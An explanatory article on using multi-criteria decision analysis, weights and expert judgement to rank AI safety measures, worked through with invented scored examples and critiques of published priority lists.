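# Weighting criteria and using expert judgement to rank AI safety measures

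## What does ranking AI safety measures involve?

An AI safety measure is an action meant to reduce risk from artificial intelligence, such as an outside audit of a model before release or a duty on companies to report incidents. Researchers and policymakers have proposed many more measures than anyone could fund, staff or enforce at once, so funders, regulators and developers have to prioritize. Ranking measures involves comparing them on several criteria, such as how much risk each would remove and how hard it would be to carry out, and using that comparison to put them in order. Since the 1970s, decision analysts have had a family of methods for doing this, called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which governments have applied to questions such as where to bury nuclear waste. The same methods can be used for AI safety, though much less measured data is available.

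Finding measures to rank is easier than ranking them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories. Testing and auditing came up most often, with 127 entries. Actions to align models with human goals and values were rarely mentioned, although the researchers consider them fundamental to preventing catastrophe. The researchers stress that the number of mentions need not reflect importance. Counting recommendations is therefore a poor way to rank measures.

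### From a long list to a scored table

The British government has published two plain accounts of the procedure, a long manual called *Multi-criteria analysis* (Department for Communities and Local Government, 2009) and a shorter guide called *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024). In both, the first step is to establish what the decision is and who is making it. A regulator choosing which duty to impose next year and a foundation with $10 million to give away can reasonably rank the same list differently, because they have different powers and answer to different people. The department wants analysts to address openly whose objectives the analysis represents, since the scores and weights will reflect somebody's preferences either way.

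The next step is to list the options. Nobody can study 831 measures closely, so a team usually screens them first, using pass marks or rough scores to cut the long list to a shortlist. A team looking for the single best measure can safely drop any measure that is dominated, meaning that another measure with about the same cost does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. This doesn't require weighing the criteria against each other. But dominance is rare in practice, and most screening relies on thresholds that somebody had to pick. "Carry on as now" also belongs on the list, because MCDA only compares the options it is given, and the winner could still be worse than doing nothing.

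A criterion is a standard the team uses to compare measures. The Department suggests choosing criteria by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one, and says there are typically six to twenty. Vague criteria make the next step harder, because someone has to state how well each measure does on each criterion.

A measure's score on a criterion is usually a number from 0 to 100. For speed, a team might give 0 to a measure that needs 30 months to take effect and 100 to one that needs 10, then score the others on a straight line between them. A measure that needs 14 months then scores 80 and one that needs 22 months scores 40, though the first is only about 1.6 times as fast. Zero is just the bottom of the range the team chose, so scores can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios.

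In this invented example, a team has shortlisted three measures and scored them on three criteria. A real example would be larger.

| Measure | Risk reduction | Feasibility | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 40 |

A would remove a lot of risk but is slow and hard to implement. B is quick and easy but removes less risk. C is in between. None dominates another, so the table alone does not determine a ranking.

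### Weights and the total

For that the team needs weights. A weight is a number stating how much a given gain on one criterion counts against gains on the others, and analysts normally scale the weights so that they sum to 1. The usual rule for combining them with the scores is the additive formula:

total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weightₙ × scoreₙ)

or, in symbols, V = Σ wᵢsᵢ, with one term for each of the n criteria.

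If the three criteria count equally, each weight is one third, the total is a plain average, and B comes first with 70. If the team cares mostly about risk reduction and sets the weights at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A comes first with 63 + 6 + 3 = 72, followed by C with 49 + 10 + 4 = 63 and B with 28 + 18 + 8 = 54.

| Weights (risk reduction, feasibility, speed) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
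| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 50 | 70 | 53.3 | B, C, A |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 72 | 54 | 63 | A, C, B |

The ranking is now reversed, although no fact about any of the measures has changed. A team that added up each row without weights would have got the first ranking, because a simple sum treats every criterion as equally important.

The last step is a sensitivity analysis, in which the team changes the weights, the scores or the formula to see whether the ranking changes. In this example, if feasibility and speed split the remaining weight equally, B ranks first until the weight on risk reduction reaches about 0.52, and A ranks first above that. Two colleagues who differ only over whether risk reduction deserves 0.45 or 0.6 would therefore fund different measures. C never ranks first under any weights, because a blend of three parts A to two parts B would match it on risk reduction and beat it on the other two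 criteria. A committee that likes C for its balance needs a different formula. Screening can also change the result, since a pass mark of 40 for feasibility would have eliminated A before any weights were applied.

The additive formula lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable only if the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on how the measure scores on a third. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical sign that this condition may not hold is that people setting weights keep answering "it depends". For AI safety, the condition can fail badly. A measure that removes no risk but is perfectly feasible and immediate would score 0, 100 and 100. It is worthless, yet under equal weights it totals 66.7 and beats both A and C.

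### Risks, measures and the next dollar

The table above ranks measures, whereas a ranking of risks shows which dangers are most likely and most severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The ratings can help a government decide which risks to worry about, but not what to do about them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures work or how tractable each risk is.

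Suppose one risk threatens 100 units of harm and the best available measure would cut it by 2%, while another threatens 20 units and a measure exists that would halve it. The measure against the larger risk would prevent 2 units of harm, and the measure against the smaller risk would prevent 10. Using a ranking of risks to choose measures therefore requires knowing which risk each measure acts on and how strongly. The long list is little help with this because many of its 831 entries don't specify a risk that they address.

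A funder deciding where to put more money or time also needs to know how much a little more effort would add to what people are already doing. A vital measure can be a poor choice for the next grant if it already has plenty of money, or if a grant of that size would make no difference to it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives two top-ten lists for the same field, one by importance and one by cost-effectiveness, which sets importance against the effort required and the work already under way. Its experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first for importance, and an open hub of security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. Neither appears in the other top ten. Only two areas made both lists: systems for sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents,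 which carry out tasks with some autonomy.

Funders also tend to pick several measures at once, and the best set of three may not be the three ranked highest. The Department's manual has an example from nuclear waste. Analysts in the United States had ranked five possible disposal sites, and the government wanted to investigate three. Ralph Keeney, one of the founders of MCDA, reworked the problem to find the best combination, because investigating two very similar sites at once would not have been cost-effective. Funding two auditing schemes that catch the same faults would raise the same problem.

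The Government Analysis Function's basic method for spending a fixed budget is to rank options by benefit per unit of cost and fund them in that order until the money runs out. This is why it keeps cost out of the weighted criteria. The method also requires scores on a scale where zero means "no value", which isn't true of many 0–100 scales.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many people who direct money or careers towards AI safety use three criteria to decide where the next dollar should go. Importance is the size of the problem, tractability is how readily extra work solves it, and neglectedness is how little work it gets now. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, traces the framework to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the funder that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. The funder's *Strategic cause selection* still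 describes its criteria as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the criteria scale, solvability and neglectedness, and adds personal fit because its readers are choosing their own careers.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the framework a quantitative form in 2014:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
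- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that researcher-hours can replace dollars.

For example, suppose that solving a problem completely would prevent 10,000 units of harm, so solving each 1% of it would prevent 100 units. If the world spends $20 million a year on the problem, an extra $1 million is a 5% increase. If each 1% increase in spending solves 0.4% of the problem, the extra $1 million solves 2% and prevents 200 units of harm. If the world were already spending $200 million a year, an extra $1 million would be a 0.5% increase and would prevent 20 units.

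These factors multiply, whereas the additive formula adds. Someone who scores importance, tractability and neglectedness out of 100 and takes a weighted sum gets a number that no longer measures good per dollar. (Adding is fine if the scores are logarithms, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them.)

Using the terms importance, tractability and neglectedness loosely can also lead to triple counting. A neglected problem may look tractable because nobody has tried the easy things yet, and important because nobody has reduced it, so its neglect can raise its score on all three criteria. The formal definitions avoid this, but they also make neglectedness unnecessary for anyone who can directly estimate how much of the problem an extra dollar would solve.

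The framework began as a way to compare whole causes, such as global health or pandemic prevention. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends the same steps for comparing projects within one area. A funder can therefore ask how much harm incident reporting would prevent if it worked fully, how much progress extra funding would bring, and how much funding it already has.

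### Facts, values and missing evidence

Ranking AI safety measures involves factual judgements and value judgements, which broadly belong in the scores and the weights respectively. For example, how much compulsory audits would reduce the chance of a serious accident is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer. How much a year's delay matters compared with a given cut in risk is a question of values, which cannot be settled by evidence about audits.

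The Government Analysis Function's guide assigns judging performance and weighting criteria to different people. Where objective evidence about performance is missing, subject experts judge how well an option would do, and they should keep their preferences out of it. The weights come from "decision stakeholders", the people whose preferences the analysis represents, and analysts should not rely on these stakeholders to judge performance. One person may fill both roles, though they should presumably take care to keep them separate.

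Separating scores from weights helps when people disagree. A critic who thinks measure A should score 60 for risk reduction instead of 90 can present evidence, but one who objects to the weight of 0.7 has to argue about priorities or find out who had the authority to set them. Saeri and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement among their experts. Disagreements about who is exposed to a risk were largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve them. Disagreements about who is responsible for dealing with a risk were largely normative, so more data would not resolve them.

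A score out of 100 already contains a value judgement, so the two jobs are not fully separate. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. The number of calls is a fact about the system, but the curve that converts calls into points reflects how much people want the extra capacity. If an expert gives a measure "70 for risk reduction" without defining the scale, the number combines a forecast with a preference, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

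In some fields, data could supply most of the forecast. British public spending policy assumes this, so officials may use MCDA only on the long list and should then appraise the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The data needed for that second stage are seldom available in AI safety. The outcomes that worry many people most, such as an advanced system escaping human control, have not happened on a catastrophic scale or may lie years ahead, so there is no rate of disasters to compare before and after a measure. Estimates for cybercrime can draw on past cases, but for risks such as misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, Saeri and colleagues note that the lack of historical base rates makes experts' probabilities especially hard to calibrate. Success is also hard to observe, because a year without a catastrophe could mean either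 that an audit prevented one or that none was coming.

Teams use expert judgement where measurements are missing because they still have to make a decision, and leaving out a criterion that is hard to measure gives it a weight of zero. If the team in the example dropped risk reduction because nobody can measure it, and weighted feasibility and speed equally, B would rank first with 85 points, ahead of C with 45 and A with 30.

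## What goes wrong when criteria are unweighted or scores have no source?

A team that leaves out weights is still weighting all criteria equally, as the first ranking of A, B and C showed. How much a topic affects the ranking then depends on how many columns the team happened to give it and on where each scale starts and ends. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes adding up the scores in each row as a common, often subconscious, misuse of a table of scores, because it treats all criteria as equally important "when this has not been established".

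### Weights that nobody chose

In the invented example, B comes first when risk reduction, feasibility and speed count equally. Suppose someone objects that "risk reduction" is too broad, so the team splits it into three criteria: fewer accidents, less misuse, and less chance of losing control of a system. If each measure keeps its old risk reduction score on all three, A averages (90 + 90 + 90 + 30 + 30) ÷ 5 = 66 and moves from last place to first.

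| Criteria, all counted equally | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction, feasibility, speed | 50 | 70 | 53.3 | B, C, A |
| Three kinds of risk reduction, feasibility, speed | 66 | 58 | 60 | A, C, B |
| Risk reduction, three kinds of feasibility, speed | 42 | 78 | 52 | B, C, A |

The team has learned nothing new about any measure, but risk reduction now has three of the five equal shares, a weight of 0.6. A overtakes B at about 0.52, so A now ranks above B. If the team had instead split feasibility into legal, technical and political feasibility, B would have led by even more. A team with explicit weights can avoid this problem by dividing a criterion's old weight among its parts. Without weights, the ranking depends partly on who lists the criteria, since lawyers will probably think of three legal criteria and one technical one, and engineers the reverse.

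People can make the same mistake when they read the table without adding anything up. The Department therefore suggests giving each major theme a similar number of criteria in tables without weights. It also advises against using 0–100 scores in these tables, since they mislead readers into thinking the numbers can be added.

The ranking also depends on where each scale starts and ends. Speed in the example runs from 0 for 30 months to 100 for 10 months, so A takes 24 months, B takes 14 and C takes 22. If the team decides that 60 months is a more realistic worst case, A scores 72 for speed, B 92 and C 76, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 50 points to 20. If the team also sets the risk reduction scale to run from the worst measure on the list to the best, B scores 0, C 60 and A 100. Both choices are reasonable, but together they change the unweighted averages to 67.3 for A, 62 for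 C and 60.7 for B, and the ranking reverses again.

According to the Department's manual, the ranking should be the same whether a scale covers only the options at hand or a wider range. That is true if the weights change along with the scales. Here the team would have to halve the weight on risk reduction and multiply the weight on speed by 2.5 to restore its original ranking. A team that hasn't set weights can't make this correction. Swing weighting, which the next section explains, ties each weight to the two ends of its scale so that the weights change when the scales do.

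### Counting the same thing twice

Some British transport appraisals list both the number of accidents a scheme would prevent and the money saved by preventing them. Both figures can help a reader understand the scheme, but adding them counts one benefit twice. A table of AI safety measures would have the same fault if it had columns for both "fewer serious incidents" and "lower losses from serious incidents".

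Two criteria can rise and fall together without being duplicates. The Department's example is a drug company choosing which compounds to develop. Commercial value and unmet medical need tend to go together, since a widespread and serious disease is also a large market. The manual's test for double counting is to compare two hypothetical compounds that have the same cost and expected return and differ only in how much medical need they meet. If the company prefers the one that meets more need, it values medical need for some reason besides money, and both criteria can stay. One sign of duplication is that people want to see the scores on one criterion before they fill in the other.

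In the example, feasibility and speed need this check because B scores highest on both, C second and A lowest. Most people would prefer the quicker of two equally feasible measures, so speed should probably be a separate criterion. But if the team only cares about speed because slow projects tend to collapse before they finish, it has counted feasibility twice. Merging the two gives A 30, B 85 and C 45. With equal weights on the merged criterion and risk reduction, B totals 62.5, A 60 and C 57.5. B's lead over A falls from 20 points to 2.5.

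### What a pass mark decides

If a team uses pass marks to avoid arguing about weights, its choice of pass mark can still decide which measures survive. If the team requires at least 40 on every criterion, A fails because it scores 30 for feasibility and 30 for speed. B and C pass, each with a lowest score of exactly 40. A pass mark of 41 would have eliminated all three measures, and a pass mark of 30 would have kept them all.

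Once A is removed, C ranks first under the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, although no weights could have put C first while A was on the list. A team with those priorities has eliminated its own favourite, A, before discussing which criteria matter most.

The pass mark also imposes a harsh trade-off that few people would accept if asked directly. A score of 40 for speed corresponds to 22 months, and measure A takes 24. Those two extra months eliminate the measure that removes the most risk, however much risk it removes.

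Pass marks are sometimes justified. The Department recommends checking options early against legal and similar restrictions, to avoid wasting effort gathering data on clearly infeasible ones. It also accepts minimum levels where better performance elsewhere can't compensate for falling short. For example, a monitoring scheme that depends on a chip nobody can manufacture will not work next year, whatever its other merits. A minimum for risk reduction would also eliminate the worthless measure from the previous section that beat both A and C.

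If a large enough gain on another criterion would make the team reconsider excluding a measure, the criterion it failed is part of a trade-off and should be weighted. Even a legal limit depends on who is choosing. A regulator can't impose a duty outside its powers, but a legislature can change those powers, and a foundation can pay someone to draft the bill. "Politically infeasible" is usually a forecast, so it should be recorded as a low score with some uncertainty and is a poor reason to exclude a measure automatically.

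### The case for equal weights

Many psychologists and statisticians have defended equal weights as a deliberate choice. The best-known defence is by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He reviewed studies in which people predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several facts about each case. He compared their predictions with those from two kinds of formula. One was regression, which uses past cases to find the weights that best fit the known outcomes. The other put all the facts on comparable scales and added them with equal weights.

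In one study, professors at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with these later ratings, although Dawes had just 23 students for that comparison. (A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than chance.) A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students whose records had not been used to set the weights. Weighting the same three factors equally reached 0.48.

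| What the judges predicted | Judges | Regression, on new cases | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | not given | 0.97 |

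Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies, and they beat regression in three of the four where Dawes could compare the two on new cases. The exception covered 861 patients with 11 facts about each, or 78 patients per fact, while the studies of grades had 90 students with 10 facts about each, or 9 students per fact. This fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per fact before its weights do better than equal ones.

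Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it into an overall judgement. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but the recorded features did. The exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If X and Y are unrelated, the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

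Later work has broadly supported Dawes. Daniel Kahneman concluded that an equal-weight formula is likely to predict new cases about as accurately as a regression fitted to the original sample (quoted in Cook, 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*). He added that more recent research went further.

Dawes's argument is most relevant to AI safety where it deals with outcomes that nobody can measure. An admissions committee would like to predict whether applicants will have fulfilling careers, but it has no good definition of that and would have to wait at least 20 years for the results. It does know that intelligence and past achievement are good signs. Dawes saw no reason for the committee to rely on intuition when it could put these signs on comparable scales and add them up. Critics objected that formulas might do worse with important long-term outcomes. He replied that distant outcomes are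 harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had explained why formulas would lose more accuracy than people.

A team ranking AI safety measures could say much the same. It has no outcome data for estimating weights, it has plenty of experts who know what to look for, and the alternative may be a committee's overall impression.

But these results hold only under three conditions. First, the scores must be on comparable scales. Dawes calls equal weighting "nonsensical" otherwise. (Raw admission test scores ran from about 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so grades would hardly affect a simple sum.) Second, a higher score on each criterion must be better, whatever the scores on the others. Third, options that score high on one criterion must not strongly tend to score low on another. A careful team can usually meet the first condition and most of the second, but a shortlist of safety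 measures will almost always fail the third.

### Why a shortlist is different

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepted the mathematics behind equal weights but argued that it didn't carry over from predicting outcomes to choosing between options. Students with high test scores, for example, tend to have high grades too. But a hard decision has no option that is best on every criterion, because that option would already have been chosen. Once a team drops every dominated option, any two remaining options are each better than the other on at least one criterion. Stillwell and Edwards also connected the removal of dominated options to a ranking's sensitivity to weights.

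For two criteria, McClelland gives a formula for how closely the equal-weight totals match the totals that the right weights would give:

ρ = √( (1 + r) ÷ (2 × [1 − 2(1 − r)w(1 − w)]) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of totals, w and 1 − w are the true weights on the two criteria, and r is the correlation between the criteria. Suppose the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the criteria are uncorrelated (r = 0), ρ is 0.89, which most people would call a good match. McClelland estimated that r is about −0.93 when the options involve a moderate trade-off. In that case ρ falls to 0.35, and equal weights would account for about 12% of the variation in the true totals. In the A, B, C example, the correlation between risk reduction and feasibility is close to −1.

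A second difference is that an admissions office makes many choices and can be content if most of them are good, whereas a funder picking one measure benefits only from that one. McClelland therefore also calculated how much value a decision maker loses by choosing with the wrong weights. In one example, the options lie along a quarter circle, so the squares of an option's two scores add up to 1. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option scores 0.95 and 0.32 and is worth 0.79. Equal weights would select the option that scores 0.71 on both criteria, which is worth 0.71, or 90% of the maximum. Swapping the two weights would lose 40% of the maximum.

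The loss from equal weights depends on how sharply the criteria conflict. In McClelland's model, equal weights lose at most 8.3% of the maximum value when the trade-off is very weak, meaning that some option is nearly the best on both criteria. They can lose as much as 46.7% when the trade-off is severe. These percentages depend on each scale's zero point, so they are better for comparing cases than for measuring absolute harm.

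McClelland also describes a real case, from Newman (1976), in which the loss from equal weights was moderate. The Automobile Club of Southern California had chosen weights for 11 features of cars. Newman scored 24 cars with those weights and then with equal weights. The car that came first under equal weights scored 59 by the club's weights, 13% less than the 68 scored by the club's first choice.

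Dawes and McClelland draw opposite conclusions from a dispute over police bullets. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker from firing back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers suggested equal weights. The bullet chosen this way was more effective than the one in use and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

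Dawes saw this as a success for choosing the right criteria and adding them up. But a bullet that is better on both criteria beats the old one under any weights, so the improvement wasn't due to equal weighting. Equal weighting only determined which of the good bullets the city got. McClelland went back to the data on 80 bullets and found that only three could win, whatever the weights. Equal weights selected a compromise that scored 0.28 for stopping power and 0.86 for avoiding injury. For someone whose true weight on stopping power was 0.7, that compromise was worth only 65% as much as the best choice.

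McClelland's main practical finding is that people mostly need to get the order of the weights right. He suggests ranking the criteria by importance and turning the ranks into weights, so that three criteria get 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. In the car example, this selected the same car as the club's full weights. But in the A, B, C example, it gives A 60, B 63.3 and C 58.3, so B would win even for a team that should prefer A because its considered weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, a later simulation study, found that judgements of how many times more one criterion matters than another led to better decisions than rank orders at some levels of random error in the responses.

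The defence is weaker still because there are no observed outcomes. The predictions in all five of Dawes's studies could be checked against the truth, which nobody can do for a ranking of measures against catastrophes that have not happened. It is also unclear what "the truth" would be for such a ranking. When grades and test scores are used to predict something else, a weight is wrong if it makes the prediction worse. But people ranking measures care about risk reduction and speed for their own sake, so the weights are value judgements that Dawes's results can't settle.

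Equal weights still have good uses. A team might estimate feasibility from three signs: whether a similar measure exists elsewhere, whether the people needed are available, and whether the companies affected support it. These are all signs of one underlying fact, as test scores and grades are, so Dawes's argument applies fairly well. Equal weights may also be good enough for a first cut of a long list, because many of the ideas still on it are weak on every criterion. And people who can't agree on weights may settle on equal ones as a fair compromise, as in Denver. They should record the weights as a choice, so that others can object to it.

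### Scores without a source

Good weights don't make up for scores that nobody can check. Under weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, measure A comes first because it scores 90 for risk reduction, but C would overtake it if that score fell below about 77. The 90 might come from a field trial, a survey of experts or one person's guess, and it would look the same in a spreadsheet. If it was a guess that could easily have been 70, the team doesn't know whether A or C is better.

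Scores can also share a source without anyone noticing. Suppose A's 90 and C's 70 both come from one study of audits, and a correction to that study cuts both by a third. A then totals 51, C totals 46.7, and B comes first with its unchanged total of 54. One error was enough to change the ranking, but a reader without the sources would think two separate estimates had to be badly wrong before B could win.

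It also matters who gave each score. The Department's manual warns that the people best qualified to score an option may also have a stake in the decision, which can influence their scores without their realizing it. It recommends finding experts with no stake in it, or else testing how much the ranking depends on the scores in doubt. An outsider can't do either without knowing who gave which score.

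Adding decimal places to a score does not make it more reliable. The Longterm Wiki's effectiveness matrix, for example, gives precise percentages for AI safety measures, but each percentage is an unverified claim until the reader finds the source for that cell and checks that it measured the same thing.

### Two public shortlists

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a list in 2023 of twenty projects that might reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The researchers had collected about 300 ideas and scored them with a weighted formula, spending about two minutes on each. They asked one or two trusted people in each field about the best ones, spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, and removed projects that were too sensitive to publish. The process took about 100 hours.

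The team estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of work, which would mean losing about eight of the twenty. It acknowledged that it had evaluated ideas in the abstract, although it thought success would depend heavily on who carried them out. About 40% of the original ideas concerned AI, mainly because the team had better access to AI ideas through its networks.

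In the comments below the list, a reader asked how the formula dealt with cost-effectiveness. One of the researchers explained that the cost score was usually based on a rough proxy and that the impact score was "basically just a guess". The impact score was for a very good outcome, at about the 90th percentile, because the team expected most of the benefit to come from a few great successes. A second criterion covered possible harm. This approach is acceptable for a two-minute screening, but a reader who saw only a column headed "impact" would probably take it for an average, and a team that cared more about reliable results would want a different number.

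Rethink Priorities did not publish the scores. The researcher explained that the inputs were extremely uncertain and that people might rely too much on a ranked list from a respected organisation, even with heavy caveats. The concern is reasonable, but without the scores an outsider can't tell whether a project missed the list because of its cost, expected impact or risk of harm. Publishing each score with a range and a note such as "two-minute guess" would have addressed part of the concern and still let people disagree with specific entries.

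The list also shows how quickly a score can go out of date. One project was to help AI companies coordinate on safety. Soon afterwards, several leading companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body with a similar aim. Replying to a comment about this, a team member agreed that the project was probably less tractable and less neglected than when they first shared the idea. If a score is published without a date and a reason, readers can't tell that news like this may be grounds for revising it.

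Rethink Priorities later commissioned the researcher Michael Dickens to review the field for neglected opportunities. Dickens did most of his screening before he listed projects. He set aside technical safety research, mainly because it already receives much more funding and because other people are better placed to find its gaps. He set aside policy research in favour of advocacy for similar reasons, citing an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. He also left out topics such as the welfare of digital minds, because he saw no way to solve those problems before AI transforms society and found it hard to weigh their importance.

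Each of these choices rules a whole area in or out, so even a superb technical project could not have made the final four, although Dickens doubts he would have recommended one anyway. But he gives his reasons at each step, and lists the pros and cons of each project without ranking the four. A reader who thinks political advocacy tends to backfire can find the passage where he considers this and see how the recommendations depend on it.

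Dickens also says that his recommendations rest on some idiosyncratic beliefs, that he had three months for the work and spent only an hour on some topics, and that he has no background in policy. When he argues for work on how AI will affect animals, he puts the chance that an AI aligned with human values would be good for them at "(say) 80%", where "say" marks the number as an illustration. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, cites "quick estimates" that funding for implementing safety ideas is less than 10% of the funding for research. In the main text, Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy, and that his view is only an impression. Anyone using the 10% figure to score neglectedness would first have to find out who made the estimates and from what data.

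## How can criteria weights be set so that they mean something?

A weight records a preference, so outsiders can't check it against evidence as they can a score. They can check only who gave it and whether that person was answering a clear question. "How important is risk reduction compared with speed?" is unclear because it doesn't specify how much risk or how much time. Someone who cares far more about safety than speed might still accept a tiny increase in risk to get a measure working two years sooner.

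*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much people must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. A weight in the additive formula is a trade-off of this kind. If scores run from 0 to 1, raising a measure's score on a criterion from 0 to 1 raises its total by that criterion's weight. The weight is therefore the value of moving from the bottom of the scale to the top, and it has no definite size until someone defines those two points.

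The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family buying a car. If asked about safety in general, the family would give it a very high weight. But if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight, even though the family cares about it as much as ever, because it hardly helps them choose between the cars.

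Inexperienced analysts often ask for weights after giving only the names of the criteria, which the Government Analysis Function says is not valid. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the current British guide to appraising public spending, also recommends against simple "weighting and scoring". Where it allows MCDA, it calls for swing weighting and an expert facilitator.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people compare the gains from moving each criterion from its worst level to its best. For measures A, B and C, the team first rescales each criterion so that the worst of the three measures gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose the original risk reduction score is the percentage of serious incidents a measure would prevent, and that low feasibility means the measure needs a new law, while high feasibility means companies can act under existing rules.

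| Criterion | Worst level | Best level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 40% of incidents prevented | 90% prevented | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feasibility | 30 (new law needed) | 90 (existing rules suffice) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Speed | 24 months | 14 months | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The team then imagines a measure at the worst level on every criterion, which prevents 40% of incidents, needs a new law and takes 24 months. It chooses the one criterion it would most want to move to its best level. Suppose it chooses risk reduction. That swing gets 100 points. If the team judges the swing in feasibility to be worth 40% as much and the swing in speed 20% as much, those swings get 40 and 20 points. The Government Analysis Function recommends having people rank the swings before they give numbers, because they tend to give the same order when asked again, while their numbers vary more.

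The points add up to 160. Dividing by 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the totals are:

- A: 0.625
- C: (0.625 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.33) + (0.125 × 0.2) = 0.483
- B: 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375

A beats B here whenever the weight on risk reduction is above one half, which means that preventing 90% of incidents instead of 40% is worth more than easier implementation and a ten-month head start combined. A team unsure of its weights can discuss that comparison directly.

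Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa proposed a stricter method, the trade-off procedure, in 1976. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes it in detail. The team again starts from the worst measure, but instead of giving ratings, it says how far risk reduction would have to rise to be as good as the whole swing in feasibility. If it would have to rise from 40% to 60%, which is 20 of the 50 available points, feasibility has 0.4 times the weight of risk reduction. If the swing in speed is as good as a rise from 40% to 50%, speed has 0.2 times the weight of risk reduction. The weights must sum to 1, so risk reduction gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.625, and feasibility and speed get 0.25 and 0.125, as before.

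This takes longer and the questions are harder, but the answers are easier to dispute. A critic can accept or reject the statement "we would give up ten percentage points of prevention to finish ten months sooner", but may not know how to judge the same trade-off when it is expressed as a weight of 0.125 for speed.

### When a new option stretches the scale

Suppose somebody proposes a fourth measure, D, which scores 0 for risk reduction, 60 for feasibility and 60 for speed. D is worse than B on every criterion. A team might still keep D on the list because it could be very cheap, and the Government Analysis Function warns against dropping dominated options before considering cost.

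The worst level of risk reduction is now 0% of incidents prevented, so B's rescaled score on that criterion rises from 0 to 40 ÷ 90 = 0.44, and C's rises from 0.6 to 0.78. If the team keeps its old weights, B now ranks above A.

| | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three measures, swings 100, 40, 20 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.483 | – | A, C, B |
| D added, weights not revised | 0.625 | 0.653 | 0.594 | 0.200 | B, A, C, D |
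| D added, swings 180, 40, 20 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.133 | A, C, B, D |

The team's views of A and B are the same as before, but it mistakenly applied a weight given for one swing (from 40% to 90%) to a larger one (from 0% to 90%). The new swing covers 90 percentage points instead of 50, so if every point is equally valuable, its weight should be 1.8 times as large, or 180 instead of 100. That gives weights of 0.75, 0.167 and 0.083, and restores the order A, C, B, with D last.

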